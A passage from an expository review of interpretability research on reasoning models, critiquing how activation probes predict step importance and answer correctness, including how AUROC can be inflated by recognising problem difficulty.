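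A probe can predict importance scores well even when the scores reflect an artifact. If a short token limit makes late sentences look important, a probe that recognises late sentences will predict the scores well. Probes can also give conflicting results from the same vectors. Subhnil and colleagues compared incorrect solutions from which the model could no longer recover with incorrect solutions from which it still could. In random pairs with one of each kind, a probe trained on final answers gave the unrecoverable solution the higher chance of being correct 76% of the time. A probe trained mainly on the success rates of continuations did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not be the only reason for the gap.

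In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) define importance by deleting steps from a correct solution instead of resampling them. They then make the model answer immediately. If at least four of five answers are still correct, and the model still assigns the shortened text a fairly high probability, they leave those steps out. A later step may already contain the result of a deleted one, so this tests whether the model can finish without the deleted step, but not whether it could have reached the later step without it.

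Deletion guided by a gradient-based measure of each step's influence left 18% to 31% of the steps. Deletion in random order left 22% to 33%, and it left fewer steps than guided deletion in one of ten comparisons. Which steps count as important may therefore depend partly on the order of deletion.

Probes distinguished important from removable steps with 80% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which read only the text, reached at most 60%. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain information that the text probably doesn't provide.

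However, they also gave one model's reasoning to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted importance for the first model about as accurately as a probe on the first model's own activations. The second model had only the text, so the text must contain the information. The gap more likely exists because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled steps and Gemini was trained on none.

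The probes' reported accuracy may also be somewhat too high. Nikankin and colleagues reported the best test accuracy from 30 rounds of training, which favours lucky results. They also divided the data by step, not by problem, so their probes, like those of Zur and colleagues, may partly have been detecting which solution a step came from.

### How a predictor can succeed by recognising hard problems

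Bulut examined this problem for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a random correct attempt gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each and solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor could give every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, without using any information about how an attempt is going. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, it would rank 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 would be ties because both attempts are at the same problem. Its AUROC would be 0.90.

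The overall figure is a mixture of two others:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem (0.18 in the example). Within a problem, the predictor scores exactly 0.5. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC can't show that the probe has learned anything about the attempt itself.

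A problem's difficulty alone can produce scores within the range of published probes. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, while the published probes that Bulut cites reach 0.79 to 0.95.

Bulut then closely reproduced a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning, using 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect attempts, it was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and this within-problem score stayed close to chance (0.5) at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The score across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16, which suggests that the probe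 relied on traces of the question that faded as the model wrote.

Early activations may still contain some information about an attempt. When Bulut trained a probe after removing each problem's average activations, the AUROC within problems rose to 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem worked well on three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to answer without much reasoning. Bulut re-scored the texts with a 4-bit copy of the model, which could have hidden weaker signals.

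Simple baselines perform nearly as well as probes in other studies too. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe on activations to predict whether a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, and a baseline that used the model's uncertainty reached 0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subhnil and colleagues tested their probe for correct answers on problems it had not been trained on, and it scored 0.81. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

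Bulut tested predictions of success, but the same confusion can arise with predictions of importance. Important steps are concentrated in problems that the model sometimes solves, so a probe that only detects those problems will seem to detect important steps. To rule this out, a researcher can train the probe on some problems, test it on others, and check whether it correctly ranks the steps within each solution by importance.
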